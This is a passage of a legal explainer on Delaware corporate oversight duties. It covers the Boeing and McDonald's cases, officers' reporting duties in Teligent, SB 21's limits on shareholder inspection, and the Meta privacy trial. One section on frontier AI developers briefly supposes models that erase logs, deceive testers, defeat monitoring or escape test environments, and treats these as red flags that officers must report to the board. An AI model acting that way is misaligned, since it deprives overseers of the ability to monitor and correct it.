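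The results are compatible because the facts differ. The Regions directors had heard from the bank's own former lawyer that a specific practice was illegal, and a regulator later found that the bank had continued it for the money. Nobody had told Boeing's directors anything as definite about the removal of parts, and no regulator had found that Boeing delayed compliance to protect its revenue. Yim, Cohen and Weiden accept this difference in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, but they read the Boeing opinion as a return to a narrower view of the duty.

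They are right about the reasoning. McCormick let several warnings reinforce one another and was willing to believe that a board's response might be stalling. Zurn considered the warnings subject by subject and gave management's efforts the benefit of the doubt. She did not mention the Regions decision. If she had combined the FAA's notices, the false certifications and the inexperienced workforce, the funds would have had a better argument that the board knew records and inspections were unreliable. They would still have lacked evidence that the directors wanted them to be unreliable, so they would probably have lost. The difference in method will matter more in a case that falls between the two, such as one where an engineer gives the board a detailed warning of a violation, management promises to fix it, and two years later it hasn't.

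Only the Delaware Supreme Court can settle which approach prevails, and the Boeing case may not reach it. AirlineGeeks' *Court Throws Out Lawsuit Over 737 MAX Door Plug Blowout* reported soon after the ruling that it was unclear whether the funds could appeal, and it remains unconfirmed whether they have done so. Because Zurn dismissed the whole case, they would not need the special permission to appeal that the Regions directors failed to get.

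## Officers' oversight duties since 2023

Officers usually decide whether a red flag reaches the directors, who cannot ignore one they never receive. At Blue Bell and SolarWinds, the warnings apparently reached management but not the board. Yet until January 2023, no Delaware court had expressly held that officers owe their own duty of oversight.

### McDonald's and its head of human resources

Laster (2023) held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that corporate officers have a duty of oversight. The case concerned David Fairhurst, who ran human resources at McDonald's from 2015 to 2019. The company had more than 200,000 employees, and its franchises employed another two million people.

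According to the shareholders, Fairhurst and the chief executive, Stephen Easterbrook, promoted a "party atmosphere" at the Chicago headquarters, and human resources ignored complaints of sexual harassment. Restaurant workers filed complaints with the federal employment discrimination agency in October 2016 and May 2018, walked out in more than thirty cities in 2016, and held a one-day strike in ten cities in 2018. In November 2018, at a party for his department, Fairhurst pulled an employee onto his lap in front of more than thirty colleagues. McDonald's had a zero-tolerance policy, but Easterbrook recommended that Fairhurst lose half of his target bonus and sign a "last chance" letter, and a board committee agreed. The board fired Fairhurst a year later, apparently after another incident.

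Fairhurst argued that only directors owe the oversight duty. Laster answered that Allen's reasons for creating the duty in *Caremark* apply at least as well to officers. A board that meets six to ten times a year depends on full-time managers to collect the information it needs, and the federal sentencing guidelines call for senior managers to run the compliance program. The Delaware Supreme Court had also held in 2009 that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors. Officers are also agents, who act on the company's behalf and under its control, and agents must tell their principal what it would want to know.

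An officer must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own area, and must deal with any red flag that appears there or report it to a more senior officer or the board. Laster thought this was already part of the job. He asked readers to imagine an officer telling the board that gathering and reporting information was somebody else's job. If officers had no such duty, a board could not recover damages from a manager who had hidden a developing disaster.

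Laster also drew on a 2005 federal appeals ruling about Tower Air, an airline whose safety director allegedly warned officers about poor aircraft maintenance and missing repair records. The officers did nothing. "Lives are on the line," the appeals court wrote, and it could think of no explanation for their inaction except bad faith. The court was less sure that they had also breached a duty by not telling the directors. After *McDonald's*, that doubt gives officers in Delaware little protection.

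### Whose problem it is, and how bad the fault must be

An officer's duty usually covers a narrower area than a director's. The chief executive and the chief compliance officer will probably be responsible for the whole company. Other officers are responsible only for their own areas, so a chief financial officer has to set up reporting on finances but a head of sales does not. The board can change what each officer is responsible for. Laster made an exception for serious warnings, so an officer with credible information that the company is breaking the law cannot dismiss it because it falls outside their area.

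Officers, like directors, are liable for oversight failures only if they act in bad faith. Laster acknowledged the case for a stricter rule, since officers work full time, know more about their areas than directors do and earn more. But he found the usual arguments for protecting directors, such as the danger of judging decisions in hindsight, more persuasive. The bad-faith standard matters a great deal to officers because a charter cannot exculpate them for carelessness on claims that belong to the company, such as oversight claims.

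Fairhurst's own conduct made it unusually easy to infer bad faith. If a head of human resources harasses employees himself, a court can reasonably conclude that he knowingly ignored harassment by others. Laster also counted Fairhurst's failure to report the problem to the directors against him. Bad faith would be harder to infer if an officer stayed silent only because he disliked delivering bad news. Even in Fairhurst's case, Laster was unsure how to treat his conduct after November 2018, when Fairhurst joined the company's efforts to fix the problem and helped write a memo to a board committee about training and a complaints hotline.

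On March 1, 2023, Laster dismissed the claims against the directors because the shareholders had not shown that the directors responded to the warnings in bad faith. ACC Docket's *Board Oversight Duties* (2023), a guide for in-house lawyers, describes the board's response as less than ideal but reasoned. Laster dismissed the claim against Fairhurst the same day. The shareholders had argued that the directors could not decide impartially whether to sue Fairhurst because they were likely to be liable for the same events. Laster explained in *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* (2023) that this argument failed without a valid claim against the directors.

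The court had dismissed Boeing's officers from the first 737 MAX suit for a similar reason. Shareholders can usually sue an officer only if they can also show that the board cannot decide impartially whether to sue, so an officer who deceives an honest board is fairly safe from shareholder suits. Laster regarded this limit as the proper protection against a flood of suits. It leaves the decision to sue with the board, or with whoever controls the company later.

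### Two companies that sued their own managers

The scooter maker Segway sued its former president, Judy Cai, directly, so it didn't have to show that its board was compromised. According to Potter Anderson's *Segway Inc. v. Hong Cai*, the company alleged that she ignored problems with customers as unpaid bills mounted and profits suffered, and that she neither fixed the problems nor told the board. Vice Chancellor Will dismissed the suit in December 2023 because Segway had not adequately alleged bad faith, or even that any wrongdoing had occurred. Sidley's *Bad Things Can Happen to Corporations* quotes her correcting the "misimpression" that an oversight claim is easier to bring against an officer than against a director. Falling sales and late payments are ordinary problems for a company president, and if failing to report them were disloyal, nearly every unsuccessful executive could be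 sued.

The next case, which involved the New Jersey drug manufacturer Teligent, had much stronger evidence. Teligent could not sell its products without complying with FDA rules, and between 2016 and 2021 the agency sent it nine letters about problems at its main facility. The company went bankrupt in October 2021. A shareholder had already sued its leaders, and in 2023 Alfred Giuliano, whom the bankruptcy court had appointed to administer the company's affairs, took over the case on Teligent's behalf.

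The bankruptcy helped Giuliano in two ways. He had replaced the board and was suing in the company's own name, so, unlike a shareholder, he did not have to allege specific facts about the directors' partiality. His complaint only had to describe a claim that could succeed under some "reasonably conceivable" set of facts. He also had the managers' emails, whereas shareholders often have only board minutes and presentations.

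In September 2016, FDA inspectors listed five concerns about Teligent's manufacturing, and the board was due to meet within a week. In an especially damaging email exchange, the chief executive, Jason Grenfell-Gardner, pointed out that the board's slides did not mention the inspection and suggested adding something. Stephen Richardson, the chief scientific officer, replied that the board should be advised but that he didn't want a formal slide, and added that "we need to be aligned on what we say." Neither the slides nor the minutes of that meeting mention the inspection. Board minutes show no discussion of the FDA's concerns until November 2017, when Grenfell-Gardner told the directors that he did not expect the concerns to affect future approvals.

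McCormick (2025), in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* (*Teligent*), let the first-branch claim against the directors proceed because the board had no system for hearing about FDA compliance. She dismissed the claim that the directors had ignored red flags, because managers had filtered what the directors heard and played down its significance. But the same facts supported a red-flag claim against Grenfell-Gardner and Richardson, who allegedly knew about the FDA's findings and failed to report them. No court held anyone responsible for the warnings that never reached SolarWinds' board, but *Teligent* shows that managers who withhold a warning can be sued for it, at least when someone other than the old board controls the company.

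McCormick dismissed the claims against the chief financial officer, Damian Finio. Giuliano faulted him for not telling the board that Teligent's payments to a compliance consultant had reached about $3.3 million. The directors had earlier heard estimates of $1 million to $2 million. FDA compliance was not Finio's area, and McCormick could not see what harm his silence had done. She also rejected a claim based on gross negligence, because an oversight claim against an officer requires bad faith.

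None of this has been proved. In an August 21 letter ruling in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* (2026), McCormick allowed the defendants to seek judgment before trial only on their argument that some claims were brought too late. She was "far from convinced" that a trial was unnecessary on the other issues.

### Three officers at a frontier developer

No decided case addresses AI, so the duties of an AI company's officers have to be worked out from *McDonald's* and *Teligent*. *The Ungovernable Machine*, a Stanford Law School post on AI systems that modify their own code or training, argues that the duty reaches the chief technology officer who designs such a system and the chief AI officer who approves its training plan. Its examples of red flags are internal reports that the system has begun erasing logs, or that safety measurements have drifted outside their documented limits, when nobody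 has told the board's risk or audit committee.

The same reasoning suggests how the duty would apply to three other officers, although the details would depend on how the company divides the work:

| Officer | Likely remit | What should go to the board | Safest course if the chief executive blocks the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of safety | Tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and compliance with the company's safety framework | A model that exceeds the framework's limits, or a plan to release it before required tests are finished | Send the results to the board committee responsible for safety, or to an independent director if there is no such committee |
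| Chief scientist | Training plans, and what researchers learn about how models behave | Evidence that a model deceives its testers, or that a new training method makes it impossible to monitor | Tell the directors, or confirm that the head of safety has told them |
| Security chief | Protection of internal systems and of model weights, the files that make up a trained model | Theft of the weights, a model's escape from its test environment, or a serious gap that management refuses to close | Go to the audit committee, and tell the general counsel if the company may have to notify the government |

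Some of these people may not be officers, since a "head of safety" could be an employee several levels below the chief executive. Employees are also agents, so they have to pass relevant information up. But *McDonald's* concerned an executive vice president, and Laster did not say how far down the hierarchy the oversight duty extends.

The duty is clearest where a statute applies. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its definition of critical safety incidents includes some cases in which a model uses deception to undermine its developer's controls. A chief scientist who learned of such an incident could not safely leave it to the head of safety, because the exception for lawbreaking applies if the company is hiding an incident it must report. According to the Stanford post, a general counsel who never tells the board how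 SB 53 applies to self-improving systems has also failed in a specific responsibility. General counsel are already defendants in cases of this kind. According to ACC Docket, Meta's general counsel was among the officers whom shareholders sued in 2023 over human trafficking on its platforms, and Laster refused to dismiss the suit.

A dangerous model that breaks no law falls between *Segway* and *Teligent*. The head of safety should report it to the board, because it is hardly an everyday business problem and an agent's duty to inform covers anything the board would want to know. Damages are less likely. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Court of Chancery Emphasizes High Bar for Oversight Claims Against Officers* (2023) describes the oversight duty in terms of "central compliance risks" within the officer's remit, which would exclude a lawful danger.

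### When the chief executive says no

Suppose the head of safety finds that a model could help someone make a biological weapon and tells the chief executive, who says to keep the result off the board's slides. On a literal reading of *McDonald's*, the head of safety has already complied, because reporting to "more senior officers" is enough. That rule is sensible if the chief executive will deal with the problem or pass it on, but it makes little sense once the head of safety knows that neither will happen.

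Laster's opinion contains good reasons for an officer to go past the chief executive to the board. Fairhurst reported to the chief executive, Easterbrook, whom the shareholders accused of similar behavior, but Laster still counted Fairhurst's failure to tell the directors against him. Laster also quoted an earlier ruling on the insurer AIG, in which two senior managers allegedly knew of fraud involving the chief executive and should have told the independent directors. An officer owes the duty to the company, and a chief executive's instruction to hide a serious danger from the board is poor evidence that an officer who followed it acted in good faith. But no Delaware court has decided how hard an officer must try to get past a chief executive when no fraud or other crime is involved.

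Richardson's position is a warning to chief scientists. The chief executive had suggested telling the board, but Richardson himself advised against a slide. He may have wanted only to wait until the company understood the inspectors' concerns. Researchers with an ambiguous test result will often feel the same way, but a short note telling the board that the result is uncertain would protect them better than silence.

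### The safety title and the power to stop a release

The duty could make the wrong person liable. If the chief executive overrules the head of safety and the model later causes a disaster, the board might sue the head of safety, who has the relevant title and a file full of alarming results, as Segway sued Cai. The board could then defend itself under the statute that lets directors rely in good faith on officers' reports. Laster described how an officer could be liable for failing to inform a board that was not itself liable.

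An officer has to report a danger but does not have to persuade the company to act on it. Someone without the authority to stop a release can satisfy the duty by telling the people who have it. An officer who plays down the results to avoid conflict is at real risk of liability. A clear written warning weakens the directors' defense, because they can no longer say that they relied on the head of safety's assurances. The chief executive, who is responsible for the whole company, also remains exposed to liability.

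A warning protects the head of safety from damages but not from losing the job, as Jeffrey Lee said happened to him at Regions. The directors can still approve the release. If they discuss the warning honestly and the release is lawful, the business judgment rule will probably protect them, and the head of safety will have done everything the duty requires.

Reporting is easier if a head of safety has direct access to the board or one of its committees, which a board can grant. The head of safety would then not need the chief executive's permission to report a dangerous result. Under the sentencing guidelines that Laster cited, the people who run a compliance program day to day should have such access, along with adequate resources and appropriate authority.

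## The hurdles before an oversight suit can proceed

A written warning to the board protects the officer who sent it, but it helps shareholders only if they can get a copy. A small shareholder who suspects that directors ignored a danger starts with press reports and public filings. To recover anything for the company, the shareholder has to obtain internal documents and survive a motion to dismiss without having questioned any witnesses. The company may then appoint a committee to end the case. If the case goes to trial, the shareholder must prove that the directors acted in bad faith and show what that cost the company.

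### Getting the documents

Section 220 of Delaware's corporate statute lets shareholders inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing. They need a "credible basis" for suspecting the wrongdoing, which is much less than proof. In 2020, in a case about AmerisourceBergen's handling of opioids, the Delaware Supreme Court held that they don't have to show that the wrongdoing would support a suit against the directors. Shapira explains that a regulator's investigation of the company can now justify inspecting records of what the directors knew.

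Courts had also begun to order companies to produce more than board papers, especially when the risk was central to the business. In 2019 the Court of Chancery ordered Facebook's directors and top executives to hand over private emails. The shareholders who sued over the 737 MAX crashes had 630,000 pages of Boeing's documents. But courts never routinely ordered companies to produce emails. In December 2025, a court applying the old rules in a case about the advertising company The Trade Desk treated informal board materials as the exception, according to a 2026 note by the law firm Morris James.

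On March 25, 2025, the legislature narrowed the right of inspection in a statute known as SB 21. "Books and records" now means a fixed list of documents. According to Mondaq's *Delaware significantly narrows scope of stockholder inspection of corporate books and records*, the list includes:

- minutes of board and committee meetings;
- materials that directors received in connection with actions they took;
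- annual financial statements and communications to shareholders from the previous three years; and
- questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers.

The list omits informal emails, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) points out. The wording on board materials may also cause trouble in oversight cases. If directors did nothing after a safety briefing, the company could argue that the briefing was not connected with any "action." A court can order further records if the company lacks minutes or certain other listed documents. Otherwise, a shareholder who wants more must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that specific records are essential.

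The new rules apply to demands made after February 17, 2025, according to a guide on Mondaq, so there are few rulings on them. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery interprets new Section 220* (2026) describes a December 2025 case in which a magistrate, a judicial officer of the Court of Chancery, went through the list to decide which documents a shareholder could have to value a company. Later that month another magistrate ruled against Unation, which had ignored a suit by its former chief executive and largest shareholder. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery interprets Senate Bill 21's amended books and records* reports that the magistrate refused to limit him to core board materials because that would reward companies for "trench warfare." Companies that cooperate can hand over much less. Dayforce, which had agreed to sell itself to an investment firm, produced 54 documents for shareholders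 who questioned the deal, according to a court opinion on Law.co.

In a March 2026 case about Paramount, the media company, the Delaware Supreme Court made it somewhat easier to justify an inspection. The ruling dealt with evidence that emerges after a shareholder's demand and with news reports based on confidential sources. McCarter & English's *A new playbook for books and records demands* explains that such reports can help establish a credible basis. In a related case soon afterward, a magistrate gave a shareholder informal board materials because a New York Times article contradicted the formal minutes, according to Skadden's *Hindsight is 2020* (2026). Under the new list, a shareholder would probably have to argue that such a contradiction creates a compelling need.

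SB 21 most hinders claims that directors or officers ignored a red flag, because those claims depend on what particular people knew. In the first Boeing case, a director's email after the second crash suggested that he knew the board had neglected safety, but a shareholder today would have trouble getting that email.

Claims that a board had no reporting system are less affected, because their best evidence is often what the minutes leave out. Minutes are still on the list, and if they don't mention a risk, a court can still infer, as it did in the Blue Bell case, that the board had no system for monitoring it. Redacting the minutes doesn't solve this problem for directors. Shapira notes that after the *Walmart* ruling, law firms recognized that directors can't rely on a discussion while keeping its contents privileged, and some warned against the old habit of short, uninformative minutes.

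Good records can also defeat a suit. In the door plug case, Zurn read the Boeing documents the pension funds had quoted and found management's plans for fixing the problems alongside the warnings. Cooley's *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case* advises companies that strong records help from the inspection stage onward. Boards therefore have a reason to discuss safety and record their decisions, but also to write minutes with a future judge in mind. Emails are one of the few ways to tell whether a well-documented discussion was sincere, and SB 21 makes them much harder to get.

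Inspecting a company's records can take a long time, and claims presumptively expire after three years. In the litigation over AmerisourceBergen's opioid sales, the Court of Chancery was willing to count the three years back from the date the shareholders sued for documents instead of the date they sued the directors. Shareholders who investigate diligently therefore don't necessarily lose their claims while the company resists an inspection.

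### Showing that the board cannot decide

A shareholder can ask the board to sue, but a refusal by impartial directors usually ends the matter. Most plaintiffs therefore argue demand futility, meaning that there is no point in asking. Under the Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), a judge asks three questions about each director:

1. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
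2. Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
3. Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

If the answer to any question is yes for at least half of the board, the shareholder can sue without asking first.

*Zuckerberg* concerned a plan to let Mark Zuckerberg sell most of his Facebook shares and keep voting control. Facebook dropped the plan after shareholders sued, but it had spent more than $20 million on its defense and paid the shareholders' lawyers more than $68 million. A pension fund then sued to make the directors repay the company. Facebook had nine directors, so the fund had to disqualify five. Facebook did not defend the impartiality of three, and the fund conceded that two others were impartial, so the fund had to disqualify two of the remaining four, which it failed to do. It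 alleged that Peter Thiel was a close friend and mentor of Zuckerberg's and that Reed Hastings's company, Netflix, bought advertising from Facebook, but the court required specific facts showing that such ties were important enough to affect a director's judgment.

Suppose a company with twelve directors has broken a safety law, people have died, and a shareholder alleges that the board ignored a written warning. The shareholder has to disqualify six directors:

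| Directors | What the complaint shows | Can they judge the demand fairly? |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive | Knew of the violation and kept it off the full board's agenda | No, because of likely liability |
| Four members of the safety committee | Read the warning and deliberately did nothing | No, because of likely liability |
| One new director | Earns most of her income from a firm the chief executive controls | No, because she is not independent |
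| Three other longtime directors | Never saw the warning | Yes |
| Three new outside directors | Joined after the deaths | Yes |

The shareholder has exactly enough disqualified directors, but the court counts the directors in office when the suit begins. If one committee member had retired and been replaced by an independent outsider, only five would be disqualified, and the court would dismiss the whole case, including the claim against the chief executive. A claim that the board had no reporting system at all would be less vulnerable to such a change, because it could also disqualify the three longtime directors who never saw the warning.

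Boeing had twelve directors when the pension funds sued over the door plug. Zurn wrote that the funds had to show a likelihood of liability for "a majority" of the board, or seven directors, although *Zuckerberg* requires only half. The difference did not matter because she found no bad faith by any director.

Directors in oversight cases have usually taken nothing for themselves, so most of these disputes depend on whether they are likely to be liable. The judge therefore has to assess the merits of the claim at the first motion, before the shareholder can question the directors or demand their emails. The Supreme Court wrote in *Zuckerberg* that it helps to consider the strength of a claim separately from the directors' impartiality, but judges can rarely do so in an oversight case. Causation also comes up at this stage. Shapira thinks the company's losses should matter little this early,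 but Zurn required the funds to connect each warning with the harm that followed.

Hamermesh and Wachter (2017), in *The Importance of Being Dismissive*, defend early dismissal because it separates good suits from bad ones before either side has paid for full discovery. They acknowledge that this depends on whether shareholders can obtain the facts. Shareholders could do so more easily when they could use section 220 to get emails. If a director's knowledge appears only in messages that shareholders can no longer get, a judge may dismiss a good claim for lack of detail.

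Shareholders also try to rely on findings from other courts. The pension funds argued that Boeing's directors could not be impartial because securities claims against them had survived a motion to dismiss in federal court. Zurn disagreed, because those claims concerned what Boeing had told investors about its oversight, and the federal order contained no detailed findings about the directors' state of mind. Companies have had trouble doing the same. After a two-month trial, a federal court in West Virginia found that AmerisourceBergen's opioid controls had complied with the law, and the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight suit because of that finding. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in December 2023, because the facts were still in dispute and the lower court should not have adopted another judge's version of them.

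When claims against directors fail, claims against officers usually fail too, on the theory that directors who don't risk liability themselves can decide whether to sue an officer. Shapira doubts this because an officer who is sued may produce documents that embarrass the board, which gives even directors who face no claim a reason not to sue.

### What exculpation removes

An exculpation clause in a company's charter, under section 102(b)(7), spares directors from damages for carelessness but not for bad faith or disloyalty. It also makes directors harder to disqualify. The clause covers only money, so a court can still order directors to do something or stop doing it. If a shareholder seeks only damages, the complaint must describe conduct by each director that the clause doesn't cover, or the court will dismiss that director from the case.

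The pension fund in *Zuckerberg* argued that a careless board decision should excuse it from asking the board to sue, even if the directors could not owe damages. The Supreme Court disagreed, because such directors have no damages to fear from the suit. A shareholder who proves only gross negligence cannot recover damages from the directors, and that protection also leaves them fit to decide whether the company should sue them.

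In 2022 the legislature let companies exculpate certain senior officers too, but only for claims that shareholders bring on their own behalf, for example over a merger. The company, or a shareholder acting for it, can still sue a careless officer, so the change does not protect officers in derivative oversight suits. Their protection comes from *McDonald's*, which requires proof of bad faith.

### How many suits survive

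*Three Lessons From Three Years of Post-'Marchand' Caselaw* (Stuhlmiller and Mammarella, 2022) counted 21 published trial court opinions on motions to dismiss oversight claims between the *Marchand* decision in June 2019 and November 2022. Five claims (24 percent) survived, four of them in the first nine opinions and only one in the next twelve. Both lawyers work at Richards, Layton & Finger, which often defends directors, but their figures fit McCormick's statement in October 2025 that her court had dismissed nearly 80 percent of oversight suits since *Marchand*.

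Stuhlmiller and Mammarella suggest that boards may have improved their procedures after *Marchand*. Alternatively, the early victories may have encouraged weaker suits. The count leaves out shareholders who inspected the documents and decided not to sue, so it does not measure how often suspicions are justified.

Courts still occasionally let oversight suits proceed. In January 2026 the Court of Chancery allowed one over sexual misconduct to go forward against a company's directors and chief executive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026). But a suit that survives a motion to dismiss is still far from won. In *Oversizing Caremark*, Shiman (2025) examined every Delaware oversight case since the doctrine began and concluded that the doctrine has changed boardroom practice but has rarely led to liability.

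### A committee that can end the case

After losing the motion to dismiss, a board can appoint a special litigation committee of directors who had no part in the events. Open Casebook's *Shareholder Litigation* explains that discovery often stops while the committee investigates. If the committee wants to drop the case, the court examines whether the members were independent and their investigation was reasonable. The court may also choose to apply its own business judgment.

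AmerisourceBergen's one-person committee recommended dropping the suit over repackaged cancer drugs. The shareholders objected to the committee member's social ties with former directors and to the quality of his investigation. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit anyway, and in 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed without further comment. A committee can also decide to pursue the case, as Blue Bell's did.

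Shapira thinks courts should defer less to these committees in oversight cases. Regulators and shareholders have usually uncovered most of the facts by the time a committee starts work, so it has less to add. He also objects to treating the committee's decision as an ordinary business choice. Directors may not choose to break the law for profit, so he questions why a committee of directors may choose to forgive those who did.

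His argument is strongest when the lawbreaking made money for the company and harmed other people. But a committee also has to consider the cost of the suit, and an independent director could honestly decide that a valid claim would recover too little to justify it. A court could respect that judgment and still look more closely at a one-member committee, whose work ends a case that a judge has already found plausible.

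### Proving the company's loss

A derivative suit recovers the company's losses, such as fines, recall costs and payments to victims. Because a breach of the oversight duty is a breach of loyalty, Shapira expects courts to resolve doubts about causation and the amount of damages against directors once a shareholder has proved bad faith. A judge can also try liability first and calculate the company's losses after the cases against it have finished.

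Directors' liability is less clear when breaking the law was profitable. Suppose a company saves $80 million by ignoring a safety rule and later pays $50 million in fines and settlements. Under the traditional "net-loss" rule, the directors owe nothing because the company came out $30 million ahead. If it had saved only $20 million, they would owe $30 million. Shapira argues that this undermines the rule against lawbreaking for profit, because directors escape liability whenever the violation is profitable enough. The usual reply is that the company would otherwise keep the profit and make its directors cover the penalty. He mentions a proposal to put the directors' payments into a fund for the people injured, which would answer that objection but also change the purpose of a derivative suit.

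A shareholder can instead ask executives to return bonuses they earned while the company was breaking the law. Shapira believes the shareholder would not have to prove that the executives' conduct caused a loss. But the sums are usually smaller, and insurance can pay more than executives can from their own money.

### Who pays

Section 145 of the corporate statute governs indemnification, the company's reimbursement of directors and officers. In a derivative suit, the company can pay their legal expenses if they acted in good faith, and it can advance those expenses while the case continues. It generally cannot reimburse them for a judgment or settlement, because that would return the money it had just recovered from them.

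The company can, however, buy insurance against liabilities that it could not itself reimburse. Side A coverage is the part of the policy that protects individuals directly. Policies commonly exclude deliberate fraud, crimes and illegal profits, but often only once a final judgment has established the misconduct. Depending on the policy's wording, a director might therefore lose coverage if a judge finds bad faith after a trial, but usually would not lose it by settling without any admission.

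Both sides therefore have a strong reason to settle before judgment, while the insurer's money is still available. Blue Bell had little insurance, which weakened that incentive. Settlements are one reason so few cases establish what the duty requires. Shapira notes that corporate decision-makers almost never pay out of their own pockets, but he thinks the law still deters them because they dislike giving sworn testimony and having their emails made public. SB 21 reduces the exposure of emails in the early stages, but its new list no longer limits what the plaintiff can request once a case reaches full discovery.

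### When a bankruptcy trustee sues

Most of these obstacles exist because a shareholder is trying to take a decision away from the board. If the company goes bankrupt, a court-appointed trustee or plan administrator may take control of its claims, and can then sue without making a demand, needing section 220 or facing a committee appointed by the old board. The Teligent suit was brought this way, and *Rare Del. Oversight Ruling Sends Governance Wake-Up Call* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2025) calls it a "rare direct action."

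Trustees still have to prove bad faith and the company's loss, and exculpation protects directors against trustees' suits as well. Insurance can also be a problem, because many policies exclude suits by the company against its own leaders. Policies often make an exception for bankruptcy trustees, but a trustee has to check whether the company's policy does.

The same misconduct can therefore be more dangerous for directors if it bankrupts the company. If the company survives, the directors can replace retiring colleagues with independent outsiders and rely on the demand requirement. If it goes bankrupt, someone with no loyalty to the directors may read their emails and decide whether to sue.

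## The dispute over the wider duty since 2019

Most oversight suits still fail, but shareholders have gotten further with them since *Marchand*. In 2022 Glasscock, the judge in the SolarWinds case, wrote that these claims had "bloomed like dandelions after a warm spring rain." Scholars disagree about whether courts were right to let that happen and about how much has changed. Scholars on all sides can cite the privacy suit against Meta's directors, which went to trial for one day in 2025.

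### Why some scholars welcome it

Shapira attributes the revival to two changes. Courts became more willing to fault directors for what they didn't know, and they gave shareholders better access to documents that show what directors knew. He thinks the duty is needed because directors have strong incentives to stay ignorant when a company puts profit ahead of everything else. Directors have to act once they learn that a profitable product breaks the law, so staying ignorant lets them keep collecting fees. The first branch makes that ignorance risky, and the second, in his account, deals with compliance programs that exist for show and with companies that keep reoffending.

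On this view, a suit can do its work without a judgment, because directors dread testifying and having their emails exposed.

Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, makes a related argument in *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability Under Caremark* (2023). Misconduct can be profitable, so managers and shareholders don't always want to find it. But under Delaware law, directors who know the company is breaking the law can't let it continue. A duty to obtain information therefore serves the public as well as shareholders, because directors can't avoid having to act by staying uninformed.

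Strine, who wrote *Marchand*, went further after leaving the bench. In *Caremark and ESG, Perfect Together* (2021), he, Kirby Smith and Reilly Steel argued that boards should treat compliance and social risks, such as harm to workers or the environment, as a single job. A company that aims to do more than the law requires will probably still be obeying the law if it falls short. This is mainly advice to boards, and it does not follow that a court should hold directors liable for neglecting a social risk that no law covers.

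### Two different objections

Stephen Bainbridge, of the University of California, Los Angeles, objects to the duty itself in his 2022 article *Don't Compound the Caremark Mistake by Extending It to ESG Oversight*. His objection can be read as a defense of the business judgment rule. Compliance costs money, and a board has to decide how much to spend on it, just as it does for research. If judges review that decision after a disaster, they will tend to conclude that the company should have spent more. The problem is worse for social risks, because there may be no statute that sets out what the board should achieve.

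The weak point in this argument is that courts applying the duty have considered very little how much a company spends. Blue Bell's directors had to defend themselves because they allegedly had no way of being informed about food safety, not because they had spent too little on it. The objection is much stronger against proposals to extend the duty than against what Delaware courts have done since 2019.

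Shiman calls the duty "oversized," meaning that its reputation has outgrown its effect in court. He is not an ally of Bainbridge, though the word may suggest it. He returned to the argument in September 2026, in a post that opens with the Meta trial and appears in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* archive.

If Shiman is right, critics of the wider duty can't complain of ruinous judgments, although they can still complain that boards are paying for compliance the law does not require. Supporters could reply that the duty is working well if it changes what boards do without bankrupting anyone. But that reply depends on directors continuing to overestimate the danger of such judgments, because a board that believed Shiman's findings would have less reason to be careful.

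### Facebook's order and Cambridge Analytica

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, had been under a federal order since July 2012 as part of a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over allegations about its privacy practices. The order required it to get users' permission before sharing their data. According to Potter Anderson's *In re Facebook, Inc. Section 220 Litig*, Facebook also had to adopt stronger and verifiable data security.

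In 2018 the public learned that an outside developer had collected data from Facebook users without their consent. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had used the data to create targeted messages for its clients. PPC Land's *meta settles shareholder lawsuit for 190 million over privacy failures* puts the number of users at about 87 million. The FTC announced an investigation on March 26, 2018, and a shareholder sued the directors a month later. In June 2019 the board approved a settlement in which the company paid the FTC $5 billion.

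The shareholders' main accusations were that the directors had failed to make Facebook comply with the 2012 order, that they had then overpaid the FTC so that Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, would not have to pay anything himself, and that Zuckerberg had sold stock while he had inside information. The defendants denied all of it. According to Tom Hals of Reuters, they said that Facebook had robust systems for protecting data and that Cambridge Analytica had been deceitful.

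The case shows how much access to documents matters. Three other shareholders asked for company records first, and Facebook resisted, arguing that a third party's conduct could not show a breach by Facebook. Slights, the judge who had dismissed the Blue Bell suit, rejected that argument on May 30, 2019. According to Courthouse News, he found a credible basis to infer that the board had "acted with disobedience" by letting Facebook violate the order. Facebook eventually produced 33,888 pages. In February 2021 Slights also ordered the company to hand over directors' electronic messages about the FTC settlement, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Partially Grants Section 220 Demand* (2021).

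In May 2023 the Court of Chancery allowed the claims for breach of fiduciary duty to proceed against all the defendants, but the insider trading claim only against Zuckerberg. Full discovery then produced more than 1.7 million documents, totaling over nine million pages, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement, Compromise, and Release* (2025), which ended the case. The plaintiffs questioned 27 witnesses under oath, including Zuckerberg. They also accused Sheryl Sandberg, the former chief operating officer, and Jeffrey Zients, a former director, of failing to preserve evidence, and the court granted their request for sanctions in part.

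### One day of testimony and $190 million

The trial opened before McCormick on July 16, 2025, and was scheduled to last eight days. Zients was the first defendant to testify. According to BusinessWorld's *Trial begins as Meta investors try to recoup $8 billion*, he said that the board had not been trying to protect Zuckerberg when it agreed to the $5 billion payment, and that the FTC had started by asking for tens of billions. The next morning, after four failed attempts at mediation, the two sides accepted a mediator's proposal. Zuckerberg, Sandberg and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel never testified.

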